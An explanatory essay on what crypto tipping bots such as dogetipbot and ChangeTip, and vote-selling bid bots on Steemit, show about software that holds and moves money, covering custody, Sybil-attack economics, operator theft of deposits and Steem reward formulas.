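# What crypto tipping, curation, trading and reward-farming bots show about AI agents that hold and move money

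## What it means for software to hold money

Software has held and moved cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment since the early 2010s. Early examples were tipping bots such as dogetipbot, which let Reddit users send each other small sums of Dogecoin by writing a comment. Later programs sold votes on the blogging platform Steemit, traded on exchanges, and ran thousands of accounts at once to collect giveaways. From 2024, developers let systems built on language models spend money, and in 2025 and 2026 companies launched payment systems for them, including x402, which lets a program pay for a single web request. In many of these systems, some people lost money and others made money by exploiting them. Much of this activity was recorded on ledgers that anyone can read, and the record is the closest thing there is to a history of autonomous software that controls money. Understanding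 it requires some terms and one inequality.

A *bot* here means a program that operates an account or wallet by fixed rules, such as "if a comment contains this command, send ten coins." An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, including the payments. A bot with a bad rule makes the same mistake every time someone triggers it, and its author can find the mistake by reading the code. An agent chooses payments based on the text it is working from, some of which a thief may have written, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. A blockchain accepts payments from bots, agents and people on the same terms.

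### Keys and custody

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep and update together under shared rules. Its entries belong to addresses rather than to named people. An ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, begins with a *private key*, a random number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software computes a public key from the private key, and a short address from the public key. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the community-run site ethereum.org, explains that nobody can work back from the address to the private key. To pay, the holder signs a transaction with the private key. The network's computers record the transfer if the signature fits the address and the balance covers the payment, without checking the holder's name or whether the holder is human.

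A *wallet*, in the sense used here, is an address together with the private key that can spend from it. (Ethereum's own documentation keeps the word for the app through which someone uses an account, but most writing on the subject is looser.)

Anyone who can sign with a wallet's private key can spend its money. The law firm King & Spalding, writing about brokers who want to hold crypto for customers, points out that once anyone copies a key, the broker can no longer be sure of having exclusive control. The owner can't change the key, because a private key is permanent once created, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission staff bulletin *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors* (2025). While a bank customer whose card number leaks can get a new card, a wallet owner whose key leaks has to move the money out before somebody else does.

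This is especially awkward for software, because a program that pays at any hour without asking anyone needs constant access to a key or to a service that will sign for it. The bulletin separates "cold" wallets, which keep the key offline on a device or a piece of paper, from "hot" wallets, which are online and easier to attack. The program's money therefore sits in a hot wallet, and a thief can take it by breaking into the server or by getting the program to sign.

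Instead of holding their own keys, users can let a company hold them. Such a service is *custodial*, and its users own only a claim on the operator. The operator can reset a password, refuse a suspicious withdrawal or refund a customer with its own money. But if it is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt, all its customers may lose their assets at once. The SEC staff add that some custodians pool customers' holdings or use them as collateral for their own purposes. Dogetipbot was custodial, and so are some of the platforms that now supply wallets to AI agents.

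### Why a mistaken payment usually stays paid

Nobody can reverse a transaction once the network has confirmed it. *Common misconceptions about Ethereum*, also on ethereum.org, warns that nobody can retrieve money sent to a wrong address or restore access for someone who has lost both the key and its backup phrase. Irreversibility makes very small payments easier to support, because the system does not have to cover the cost of settling disputes, but it also means that a program's errors are normally final.

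The main exception comes from stablecoins, the kind of money that AI agents mostly use. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, with its own address and balance. It has no private key; its code alone determines when money leaves. It runs only when a transaction reaches it, so bots often watch for the right moment and send one. A *token* is an asset usually tracked by a smart contract, which stores a table of addresses and balances and the rules for changing them. A *stablecoin* is a token meant to keep the value of a currency. The most important one here is USDC, which the company Circle issues on several blockchains and which is meant to be worth one US dollar.

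The issuer of a token can give itself the power to block transfers. Circle, which issues USDC, can bar an address from sending or receiving the token, and can pause or upgrade the whole contract, according to *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) in the trade publication CryptoSlate. Freezing stolen tokens does not always get them back to the victim. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* (2026), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a case in which a Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC in August 2025. Circle did so immediately. In December a judge told the company to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no technical means to do this, which several crypto experts doubted, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint.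 Circle's larger rival Tether does destroy tokens in thieves' wallets and reissue them, $1.1 billion worth by its own count. Tether also grants some police requests without a court order, while Circle insists on legal process.

The harder problem is that a stablecoin transfer can take seconds, while a court order takes far longer. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle either declined a request to freeze funds or received the court's order too late. For a program that makes hundreds of payments an hour, the ability to freeze funds is only slightly better than no safeguard.

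Every blockchain transaction also carries a network fee, called *gas*, which is meant to make spam expensive. *Gas and fees*, another ethereum.org guide, gives an example. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of gas. If the network's base price is 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and the sender adds a tip of 2 gwei per unit, the fee is 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The sender pays even when the transaction fails partway through.

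Cheaper networks have weakened that deterrent. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the gas for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. The top of the paper's range, $554,000, is still under half a cent per payment. The payers didn't pay this gas themselves, because in x402 a service called a facilitator puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the gas.

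### When a thousand identities beat one

An ordinary Ethereum account costs nothing to create, and a program can make a thousand of them in moments. Accounts or wallets that one party runs and passes off as separate participants are called *Sybil identities*. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term to computer science in a study of computer networks with no central manager. These networks are protected by having several machines do or store the same thing, which fails if those machines are really one. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

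That result concerns what is possible. Whether anyone bothers is a question of price. Suppose a platform pays a reward *r* to every identity that meets some condition, and that creating an identity and meeting the condition costs *c*, counting gas, labour and anything else. Someone with *n* identities makes

*n* × (*r* − *c*).

Each additional identity adds *r* − *c*, so creating more is profitable whenever *r* is greater than *c*. If the reward *r* is $5 and the cost *c* is $0.50, an honest user with one wallet makes $4.50. Someone with 1,000 wallets spends $500 and collects $5,000, for a profit of $4,500, and the platform reports that one person as 1,000 new users.

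If the platform disqualifies a fraction *q* of the fake wallets after their owner has paid to set them up, the condition for profit becomes (1 − *q*) × *r* > *c*. With the same numbers, the scheme stays profitable until the platform catches nine wallets in ten.

Many platforms divide a fixed pot among users instead of promising each a fixed sum, so each fake wallet shrinks everyone's share, including the cheat's. This limits how many fake wallets are worth creating, but the limit is high. Suppose a pot (*R*) of $50,000 is shared among 10,000 genuine users (*N*), who would get $5 each, and claiming a share costs $0.50 per wallet (*c*). A lone cheat profits most with √(*RN*/*c*) − *N* wallets, or about 21,600. Each share is then worth about $1.58. The cheat takes 68% of the pot and clears about $23,400 after costs, while the genuine users lose more than two thirds of what they would have received.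 If many cheats compete, they keep adding wallets until a share is worth no more than the $0.50 it costs to claim.

A platform can raise *c*, lower *r*, or stop paying per account. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, analyzed the last option for Bitcoin miners, who earn new coins by contributing computing power. They call a reward rule Sybil-proof if a miner can never earn more in total by splitting the same or less computing power across several accounts. Rewards proportional to computing power are Sybil-proof. The same arithmetic applies to *stake*, the money that participants lock up in order to take part. If rewards are proportional to stake, 1,000 wallets holding $1 each earn exactly what one wallet holding $1,000 earns, so whoever split the money has wasted $500 in set-up costs.

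Small departures from proportion can break the protection. A designer who wants to help small participants might pay by the square root of each stake. Two people with 100 units each would then get half the reward apiece. If one of them splits their stake into 100 wallets of one unit, the square roots of those wallets add up to 100, against the other person's 10, and the splitter gets 91% of the reward. Paying by the square of the stake instead rewards people for merging. Chen and colleagues proved that strict proportion is the only rule that hands out the whole reward, ignores names, and gives no gain from splitting or from a basic form of pooling, provided that participants care only about their average earnings. But proportional rewards go mostly to people who are already rich, so a platform that wants to reach many people will be tempted to go back to paying per account.

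Paying rewards in proportion to money *spent* is a much weaker remedy, despite looking similar, because people can pay themselves. Trading with or paying oneself to fake activity is called *wash trading*. If a platform returns 1% of all spending as a reward, someone with two wallets can send $100 back and forth a thousand times, recording $100,000 of spending and earning $1,000. They still have the original $100, and gas at a quarter of a cent per payment has cost them about $2.50. Faking payments is profitable for the same reason as faking identities, since each payment earns a dollar and costs a fraction of a cent. It becomes expensive only when the money ends up with somebody else.

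All these cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Once a platform pays for a measurable activity, people do it for the payment, and the measure stops tracking what the platform wanted it to track.

### What a public ledger can prove

Researchers studying fraud at a bank or an advertising network depend on the company for data. On a public blockchain, anyone can see every payment's sender, recipient, amount and time, and the record stays public. Ling and colleagues counted every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days, without sampling or asking permission, and another team can rerun the count. Investigators can also trace money backwards and find, for example, that three hundred apparently unrelated customers all received their first dollars from one address.

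The ledger does not show who controls a wallet, whether the seller delivered anything, or whether a language model, a ten-line script or a person decided to pay. Researchers infer these things by looking for wallets that share a source of funds, money that moves in a loop, identical round amounts, accounts that become active at the same time, and payments at mechanically regular intervals.

Ling and colleagues explain that AI agents make most of these clues unreliable. A legitimate agent is automated by definition, and it may well pay the same tenth of a cent for every request, day and night. A custodial platform that tops up thousands of customers' agents from one treasury leaves the same pattern as a single operator funding a crowd of fake customers. Perfectly regular timing is still some evidence of faking, though a legitimate agent can also run on a schedule. The most reliable test is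 whether the money eventually reaches a party the payer doesn't control.

Even that test has limits. A closed loop proves that the payments in it were not trade between independent parties, but not what anyone intended or that the payments bought no real service. Failure to find a link between two wallets is weak evidence that they have different owners, since a careful operator can fund them separately. Custodial services can hide activity altogether, because when one customer pays another, the service may only change two balances in its own database, which outsiders cannot see.

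Three questions cover most of what can go wrong when software makes payments. The first is what the system rewards, and whether someone can produce it for less than the reward. The second is who can spend the money, which includes both whoever holds the key and anyone who can influence the program that signs with it. The third is who can notice a loss and stop it before all the money is gone.

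## Tipping bots on social networks, 2013 to 2019

Dogetipbot, the best known of the tipping bots, ran on the discussion site Reddit and dealt in Dogecoin, a currency that two people started as a joke in December 2013. Dogecoin suited tipping because, for years, its huge supply kept each coin worth a fraction of a penny and its low network fees made coins almost free to send (Brichta 2023, *Fanning Money*). In April 2014, a tip of 50 dogecoin was worth about two US cents. The same tip in Bitcoin would have been 0.00004512 BTC, a less appealing amount to receive.

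### From comment to payment

Dogetipbot's second version, which CoinDesk's *How Dogetipbot Turned a Spoof Altcoin into a Tipping Phenomenon* (2014) describes, handled a tip roughly as follows:

1. A user sends coins to an address that the operator controls, and the bot adds the amount to that user's balance in its own database.
2. The user replies to somebody's comment with a command that names an amount.
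3. The bot, which reads comments through the interface that Reddit offers to programs, finds the command and sends the recipient a message.
4. The recipient replies "accept." The bot subtracts the amount from one balance and adds it to the other. Nothing happens on the blockchain.
5. When someone wants coins in an outside wallet, the bot sends an ordinary blockchain transaction and reduces that person's balance.

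Some other bots sent tips over the blockchain. The Reddit bot *bitcointip* looked for comments of the form "+bitcointip @RedditUsername 1 BTC" and sent the money from the tipper's Bitcoin address to the recipient's. Dogetipbot's first version, which its creator Josh Mohland adapted from the program altcointip, relied on the Dogecoin network's own software and could not keep up with the traffic. ChangeTip, a Bitcoin tipping service that also began in December 2013, kept every tip off the blockchain because of cost. It told CoinDesk (2015) that putting a tip of a tenth of a cent on the blockchain was "not feasible."

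In this design the user never signs a payment. The bot relies on the social network to establish who wrote the command, so anyone who gets into a user's Reddit account can spend that user's balance. Thieves stole from users of Tippr, a Bitcoin Cash tipping bot, this way around the end of 2017. They gained access to password-reset emails at Mailgun, which sent them for Reddit, and took over Tippr users' accounts. Then they sent the bot private messages asking for withdrawals. One victim lost control of an account despite having turned on Reddit's two-factor authentication, a second check at login.

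Tippr's creator, Rob Danielson, estimated that $2,000 to $4,000 was stolen, according to Gizmodo's *How a Reddit Email Vulnerability Led to Thousands in Stolen Bitcoin Cash*. Reddit counted fewer than twenty compromised accounts. Danielson turned off the bot's Reddit functions when he learned of the thefts, and they were working again by 5 January 2018. The bot had followed its rules throughout, but there was a weakness at an email supplier that most Tippr users had probably never heard of. Bankr, a later bot that also acts on public replies, depends on a social network's logins in the same way.

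### How a pooled wallet runs short

The operator keeps users' coins in wallets it controls, typically a small hot wallet for withdrawals and a larger cold wallet for the rest. If three users deposit 10,000 coins between them and the operator later sells 8,000 to pay the company's bills, only 2,000 coins are left to back their balances.

| Event | Ana's balance | Ben's balance | Cleo's balance | Total owed | Coins held | Shortfall |
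|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deposits | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Ana tips Ben 500 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Operator sells 8,000 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Ben withdraws 1,500 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,500 | 500 | 8,000 |

The sale doesn't change any displayed balance, and tips still work because they only change numbers in the database. Ben's withdrawal also succeeds, so the service appears sound until Cleo asks to withdraw her 2,000 coins and the wallet holds only 500.

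A deposit or withdrawal changes what the operator owes and what it holds by the same amount, so ordinary use never changes the shortfall. But new deposits refill the wallet and can delay discovery for a long time. Delay also changes who bears the loss. If the operator had stopped right after the sale and divided what was left, each user would have recovered 20% of their balance. After Ben withdraws 1,500 coins at full value, the remaining 500 cover about 6% of what the operator still owes, which includes the rest of Ben's balance.

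Outsiders can't tell from the blockchain alone whether a tipping bot's operator holds enough coins to cover its users' balances. Anyone who knows the operator's addresses can count the coins, but the record of what it owes users is in a private database. ChangeTip disclosed in 2014 that its cold wallet held 155 bitcoin. Without a figure for users' total balances, nobody outside the company could tell whether that was enough.

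### Dogetipbot

Mohland released dogetipbot on Reddit in December 2013, and his post reached the site's front page overnight. By April 2014, more than 32,000 users had a balance above zero and about 3,000 used the bot on an average day. They tipped a little over a million dogecoin daily, worth around $400. Mohland set up a company, Wow Such Business, Inc., and worked on the bot full time.

In November 2014 the company behind Dogetipbot raised $445,000 from investors led by the Australian firm Blackbird Ventures. The bot had processed more than 650,000 transactions, with a median tip of about three cents, according to CoinDesk's *Micropayments Tool Dogetipbot Wins $445k From Investors*. Blackbird's Rick Baker hoped tips would become a new way to pay for online content, and in *Cryptocurrency tipping could be the key to monetising online content* he called this a small investment carrying "a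 lot of risk."

The company's own figures show the risk. Dogetipbot was free. If it had charged a 1% fee on a million dogecoin a day at April's price, it would have earned about $4 a day. Even if all 650,000 transactions had matched April's average of 25 cents, users would have tipped about $160,000, little more than a third of what the investors had just put in.

Mohland expected the investment to support the team for twelve months. About a year later, in November 2015, he announced that he would publish the bot's code and leave cryptocurrency, which he called a "solution looking for a problem." He told Rizzo that most users wanted dollars in the end. Rizzo's report, *Dogecoin Startup Goes Open Source as Creator Says ‘Peace Out’ to Crypto* (2015), does not mention any missing coins.

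The bot ran for another year and a half. Mohland then announced in a Reddit post that the company was bankrupt, the hot wallet was empty and he had set every user's balance to zero. Gerard dates the post to 8 May 2017 in *Excerpt from chapter 9 of Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*. Mohland said that the company had laid off all its staff in 2015, himself included, and that he had kept the bot running with his own savings and credit cards. With $500 left in the bank and investors still to persuade, he "made the decision to cash out the cold storage funds," which were the users' deposits.

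Gerard writes that Mohland had stolen the coins two years before the post. If so, they were probably already gone when Mohland announced his departure in November 2015, and users spent the next eighteen months tipping each other with balances backed by few or no coins. This account rests largely on Mohland's own confession, and nobody outside the company had noticed that the coins were missing.

The total loss is unclear because the press accounts give no figure, and users were still asking after the announcement how many coins Mohland had sold. Individual losses seem to have been mostly small. One former user later recalled having about 150,000 coins in the bot and doubted that they had been worth more than €15 at the time. But the price had tripled in the month before the announcement, to about 0.12 cents, which made 150,000 coins worth $180. Mohland offered users an IOU and said he would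 buy coins back as he earned money. Because he owed coins, every rise in the price made the debt harder to repay.

### ChangeTip and TipJar

ChangeTip held its users' money in much the same way and had a similar problem with income. In November 2014 its founder, Nick Sullivan, reported 34,000 users and a record 10,000 tips in one day, about a sixth of all the tips ChangeTip had handled. Most users only collected tips, and only 9%, about 3,000 people, had deposited money, according to CoinDesk's *ChangeTip Releases New Metrics Amid Surge in Bitcoin Tipping Interest*. The company was also recruiting enthusiasts to send tips and attract new users, so some of the activity was marketing.

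CoinDesk warned that outsiders could not easily corroborate these figures, and they don't quite fit together. Sullivan counted 47,000 connected social media accounts and said that more than half of users had tipped from two or more. If half of 34,000 users had at least two accounts each, the total would be at least 51,000. (He may have meant half of the users who gave tips.)

ChangeTip planned to support itself with a 1% withdrawal fee, which it postponed from January to June 2015. In Hacking Distributed's *ChangeTip Must Die* (2014), the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer calculated that the fee would yield at most $600, because the 155 bitcoin in the company's cold wallet were worth less than $60,000. That figure assumes the wallet is emptied once, but even if the money had turned over ten times a year, the company would have earned at most $6,000. Sirer concluded that ChangeTip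 would have to fold or change its business, and worried that it would end up selling data linking Bitcoin addresses to social media accounts.

ChangeTip had raised more than $3.5 million from investors, which gave it time to address users' complaints. In September 2015 it added tips in US dollars. Some users disliked its handling of their data, its payments off the blockchain and its power to restrict their transactions, according to CoinDesk's *ChangeTip Launches ‘Decentralised’ Wallet in Bid for New Bitcoin Users* (2016). In February 2016 it launched a new wallet that gave users their own private keys. Bitcoin Magazine's *ChangeTip Launches ChangeTip Wallet, a Decentralized Version of Its Social Tipping Service* presents the wallet as Sullivan's answer to such concerns.

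Two months later Airbnb hired ChangeTip's staff. Sullivan looked for a buyer for what remained but found none. In November 2016 he announced that tipping would stop at the end of the month, but the website would stay open "for a number of months" so users could withdraw their funds, CoinDesk reported.

TipJar, a free Reddit bot for ether and other tokens on Ethereum, closed in a similar way three years later. On 6 October 2019 a developer announced that the service had seen "very little activity" and switched off the bot at once. Users had until 10 April 2020 to withdraw through the website, according to The Block's *Crypto micropayment service TipJar shutting down, citing low usage* (2019). After that date they could no longer reach their accounts, so anyone who missed the notice could lose money even though the closure was orderly.

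### Weak demand and unsupervised custody

These services closed because demand was weak. TipJar's developer gave this reason, and ChangeTip is stronger evidence because it had money and tried both obvious fixes. It added dollar tips for people who did not want cryptocurrency and a new wallet to address complaints about custody. Neither made the company worth buying, though the wallet had only a two-month trial.

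The exchange company Coinbase is a more ambiguous case. It closed its own tipping feature in February 2015, about three months after launch, by which time 10,000 users had accepted tips. Coinbase said that ChangeTip was doing better and that it preferred to support ChangeTip (Pick, 2015, *Coinbase Tips Hat to ChangeTip, Shutting down Own Tipping Feature*). If Coinbase had seen a large business in tipping, it would probably have competed for it.

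Dogetipbot had thousands of users a day, but they were giving each other three cents at a time, and no fee small enough for a three-cent payment could support a company. The mental effort of managing even tiny sums also often outweighs what the payment is worth, according to a summary in Hacking Distributed's *Posts tagged micropayments*. That objection is much weaker when one program pays another, so the failure of tipping is little evidence about future demand for tiny payments between programs. The income problem would remain, because a 1% fee on a tiny payment is just as small when a program pays it.

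Dogetipbot's users lost their coins because Mohland spent their deposits and nobody else could see it. ChangeTip and TipJar also struggled to attract users and held deposits, but they gave people time to withdraw. Mohland's lack of income gave him a reason to take the coins, and he could do so because he alone controlled the wallets. Published balances, an outside auditor, or a second person whose approval he needed to move coins out of cold storage might have stopped him or exposed him sooner.

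The two orderly closures are weaker evidence for trusting operators than they look. Most of ChangeTip's employees had jobs at Airbnb by then, whereas Mohland had maxed out his credit cards. The news reports include the announced withdrawal periods but not how many users got their money out.

Most users kept only small amounts in these bots, so a total loss was annoying rather than ruinous, and the balance was a crude limit on what a hijacked account could spend. Small balances did little to protect the pool, however, because thousands of them together were worth stealing. Custodial trading bots later collected much larger deposits under similar arrangements.

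Tips were also a cheap way to gain trust. Ryan Kennedy, who ran the Dogecoin exchange Moolah under the name Alex Green, won attention on Reddit with tips worth thousands of dollars, then raised more than half a million dollars there by selling shares in his company. Moolah shut down in October 2014 and Kennedy disappeared with the money, according to Gerard. Brichta adds that Moolah's chief executive admitted using large charity donations as publicity stunts.

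Running many accounts on a tipping service earned little by itself. Tips came out of the sender's balance, so someone who tipped their own second account only moved their own coins. To profit from fake accounts, a cheat had to persuade real people to tip them, by begging or telling a good story. The operators who shut these services cited financial reasons and lack of use, and none blamed fake accounts. Fake accounts are much more profitable on a platform that adds new money to each vote.

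## Curation bots and vote selling on Steemit, 2016 to 2026

Steemit is a blogging site that runs on its own blockchain, Steem, which started in March 2016. Readers vote on posts much as they do on Reddit, and the votes determine who receives newly created cryptocurrency. The company that built the site, also called Steemit, hoped that paying both writers and voters would bring good writing to the top.

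Fake accounts were a small problem because a vote counts in proportion to the money behind it. The people who owned that money found another way to profit, by renting out their votes. Users who counted the results on two days in 2018 found that vote-selling programs directed between a fifth and a third of the money meant for good posts.

### How a vote turns into money

To cast a vote that counts, a user buys the token STEEM and locks it, which turns it into *Steem Power*. Unlocking takes thirteen weeks, with a thirteenth of the money coming back each week. Steemit never formally published the details of its reward system, so Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the source code. The weight of a vote is

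*S* × (*p* × *w* − 0.0049) / 50,

where *S* is the voter's stake, *p* is the voter's remaining voting power and *w* is the strength the voter chooses, both between 0 and 1. A full-strength vote from a rested account therefore weighs about 2% of the stake, and it also uses up about 2% of the account's voting power. Voting power recovers by 20 percentage points a day, so a user can cast about ten full votes a day indefinitely.

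A holder can also lend stake to another account while still owning it, and the borrower votes with the extra weight. If someone owns 100 shares, lends out 50 and borrows 30, they vote with 80.

Every day the blockchain creates a fixed number of new tokens, called the *reward pool*, to reward posts. In August 2018 the daily pool was about 53,800 STEEM, or roughly $134,500 at the token's median price for the year to date. Each post receives a share of the pool seven days after publication, according to the weight of its votes. Until August 2019, the author received 75% of the post's reward and the voters, whom Steemit calls curators, split the other 25%.

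Votes are weighted by stake, so a holder gains no influence by opening extra accounts. But the rules apply regardless of who wrote a post or why someone voted for it, so a large holder could write ten worthless posts a day, vote for each and collect the author's share every time.

### Voting by the clock

The voters' quarter was supposed to reward people for finding good posts before others did. A single voter's reward is

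0.25 × *P* × (√(*a* + *v*) − √*a*) / √*T* × min(*t*/30, 1).

Here *P* is the reward for the whole post, *a* is the vote weight already on it, *v* is the voter's weight and *T* is the total weight after seven days. The last factor depends on *t*, the number of minutes between publication and the vote.

Suppose a post ends with a total weight of 10,000 and each voter contributes 100, or 1% of the total. If everyone waits at least thirty minutes, the first voter gets √100/√10,000, or 10%, of the voters' share. The last gets (√10,000 − √9,900)/√10,000, or about 0.5%. The first voter earns about twenty times as much as the last, even though both votes helped the author equally. Small votes cast before the post reaches a quarter of its final weight earn more than a proportional share, and later ones earn less.

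Splitting one vote among several accounts gains nothing either. If two accounts vote back to back, the square roots in the middle cancel, and the pair earns exactly what one larger account would. Predicting where other people's votes will go does pay. A program can do that without reading the post, for example by watching for new posts from popular authors.

The final factor in the formula discourages instant votes. A vote after one minute keeps a thirtieth of its reward, and the rest goes to the author. Li and Palanisamy looked for the effect in 539 million operations (posts, votes, transfers and so on) by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. Voting weight peaked sharply six seconds after publication and again at 1,803 seconds, in the first block after the thirty-minute penalty ended. Small holders mostly ignored timing, while larger ones contributed more to both peaks.

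The second peak makes sense as a way to earn curation rewards, but the first is harder to explain. A vote at six seconds keeps one three-hundredth of its reward, so even the first voter in the example would get only 0.03% of the voters' share, a fifteenth of what the last voter gets. Li and Palanisamy suggest that many users were still trying to vote early. Some may have been authors voting for their own posts, since they lose nothing by voting at once when the forfeited reward goes to the author.

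A person who reads a post before voting on it has little chance of earning much of the curation reward. The Steemit user rycharde, in *An Analysis of 50% Curation Rewards in EIP and HF21*, observed that people who looked for quality often voted hours after publication, when automated voters had already taken most of the reward. Rycharde advised them to set up automatic votes for their favourite authors.

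### What a bought vote did

Vote selling means accepting payment to cast a vote that carries a reward. On Steemit, an author sent a bot tokens and a link to a post, and the bot voted for the post. Many of these programs were *bid bots*, which collected payments in rounds and divided their votes among the bidders. If too many people bid in a round, each received less than they had paid.

In Rycharde's example of a single sale, an author pays a bot 1 STEEM, and the bot casts a vote worth 1.40 STEEM. The author receives 75% of the vote's value, or 1.05 STEEM, and the voters on the post share the other 0.35. The bot gets perhaps 0.21 of that share, because other people have voted as well. Together with the author's payment, this gives the bot an income of 1.21 STEEM.

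The bot borrowed most of its voting weight, so it owes rent. If it keeps a tenth of its income and passes on the rest, the accounts look like this:

| Party | Pays (STEEM) | Receives (STEEM) | Gain (STEEM) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Author who buys the vote | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Bot | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Holder who lends the stake | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Other voters on the post | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
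| All other posts | | | −1.40 |

Everyone who takes part gains, and the whole gain comes from the reward pool. The pool is fixed, so the 1.40 STEEM would otherwise have gone to other posts. If the lender would have voted for a good post, its author bears the loss, but if the lender wouldn't have voted at all, the loss is spread across everyone.

Lending to a bot paid more than the lender's alternatives and took no work. Using the same vote on a stranger's good post would have earned about 0.21 STEEM, less than a fifth of the rent. Voting for one's own post would have earned the author's 75%, or 1.05 STEEM, which was slightly less than the rent and required the lender to keep producing posts.

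Buyers could profit even when the purchased vote cost more than it returned, because other votes added to their reward. Automated voters tracked which authors bought votes and voted on their posts before the bot did, to profit from the large vote that followed.

Once many holders were selling their votes, an honest voter gave up income while the reward pool went to others. Commenting on a May 2019 Steemit announcement, one user who had opposed bid bots "since the day they appeared" admitted that they now sold almost all their votes.

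### The size of the trade

Li and Palanisamy found bought votes through the memo field, where senders can attach a message to a payment. They looked for transfers whose memo contained only a link to a recent post by the sender, then checked whether the recipient voted for that post within seven days of its publication. Of 18.2 million transfers, 5.0 million had a memo containing only a post link, and 2.9 million, or 16.17% of all transfers, led to the vote.

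The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, a little under $9 per trade. One large holder earned more than $1.5 million by lending stake to suspected bots. These dollar figures are rough because Li and Palanisamy converted every payment at the median price for the first eight months of 2018. Most of the suspected bots in one sample advertised openly, with names containing words such as "boost," "promote" or "upvote."

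The 16% is a share of payments and doesn't measure how much of the reward pool the bots controlled. The best evidence for that comes from users' own counts. FireDream's *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit* (2018) found 99 registered bid bots on 22 and 23 May 2018 and followed the 19 that accounted for 95% of their voting value. In one day those 19 bots voted for 2,225 posts by 1,488 users. The votes were worth 11,302 STEEM, about 23% of FireDream's estimate of the daily pool. With Li and Palanisamy's slightly larger pool figure for August, the share would be 21%.

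About half of the customers had less than 100 Steem Power, so many of them were small users trying to get noticed. But half of the value went to 163 posts, about 7% of the total.

A second user, crokkon, made a broader count for another day in 2018 in *What is the reward pool share of vote sellers*. Bid bots and paid voting services took 28.17% of the pool. Ordinary users who sold votes through two marketplaces, Smartsteem and MinnowBooster, brought the total to 33.43%. The two counts cover only one day each and use different definitions, so they can't show a trend, but in both counts, paid votes moved a large part of the pool.

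These estimates probably miss some sales, because a buyer could pay in Bitcoin, or from a balance held inside a voting service, and leave no matching transfer on Steem. They may also include innocent payments that fit Li and Palanisamy's pattern, such as a gift to a friend who would have voted anyway.

### Who could change the rules

No company could ban the bots on its own, because Steem's 21 *witnesses*, who run the computers that produce its blocks, decide together whether to adopt new rules. Users elect the witnesses, and these votes are also weighted by stake. Li and Palanisamy found that the largest voter in these elections controlled $19.8 million worth of stake, all of it on behalf of another user. Nineteen of the top twenty witnesses had the support of at least two of the three largest voters.

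The holder who earned $1.5 million from lending to bots also backed the top witness. A reform that hurt vote sellers would therefore need the consent of the witnesses, a group in which at least one lender to vote sellers had a strong position. Li and Palanisamy also found payments among most of the leading witnesses and their largest supporters, though ordinary business could explain many of them.

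### Would honest voting have worked?

Vote selling harmed Steemit's rankings, but the rules might have failed even if nobody had sold a vote. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) tests this with a mathematical model. Each voter has a number between 0 and 1 for how much they like each post, and a post's true quality is the sum of these numbers, with every voter counted equally. Honest voters repeatedly look at the top few posts, choose the one they like most and vote for it with a strength equal to their liking.

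If voters have unequal stakes, there is always some set of posts for which even the top-ranked post is the wrong one. For example, if a voter with three coins likes only post A and two voters with one coin each like only post B, then B is better by the model's measure, with a score of 2 to 1, but A wins the coin-weighted vote by 3 to 2.

When voters have equal stakes, honest voting sorts any list of up to 70 posts correctly. The limit depends on how fast voting power recovers. A full vote uses 2.01% of a voter's power, which takes 2,895 three-second rounds to recover, or about two hours and 25 minutes. Voting on a post lasts seven days, or 201,600 rounds, enough for 69 full recoveries, so a voter can cast 70 votes at full strength. On a longer list some votes must be weaker, and Kiayias and colleagues proved that this puts the wrong post first on some lists.

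This result is for the worst case, and its standard is one person, one vote, which Steemit never adopted. It still suggests that the rules were badly suited to a site as busy as Steemit, where bots alone were voting for more than 2,000 posts a day. In a simulation with 300 honest voters of equal stake and 100 posts, only the top three posts ended up in the right order.

Kiayias and colleagues then added selfish voters to the 100 honest ones. The selfish voters voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of the list. The post gained nothing until there were about 50 selfish voters, but with slightly more it overtook every other post. The threshold is probably so sharp because honest voters voted for an average post at about half strength, so the other posts all had scores close to 50. Even one selfish voter seriously damaged the ordering of the best posts.

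The simulation gave all 150 voters, including the 50 selfish ones, the same stake. On Steemit, one rich account could have the weight of thousands of small ones, so a much smaller share of selfish voters could have as much influence. A bot could get the same weight by borrowing stake.

### Bots that wrote and people who responded

Other programs collected rewards by publishing posts. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) tried to identify them in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, using data from February to December 2019. Two people labelled 984 accounts by hand, 325 as bots and 659 as humans. Their main test was whether an account had written ten or more texts in a row from a fixed template, changing only details such as names and numbers. The sample included only accounts with at least 40 posts or replies, so it doesn't show what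 share of all Steemit users were bots.

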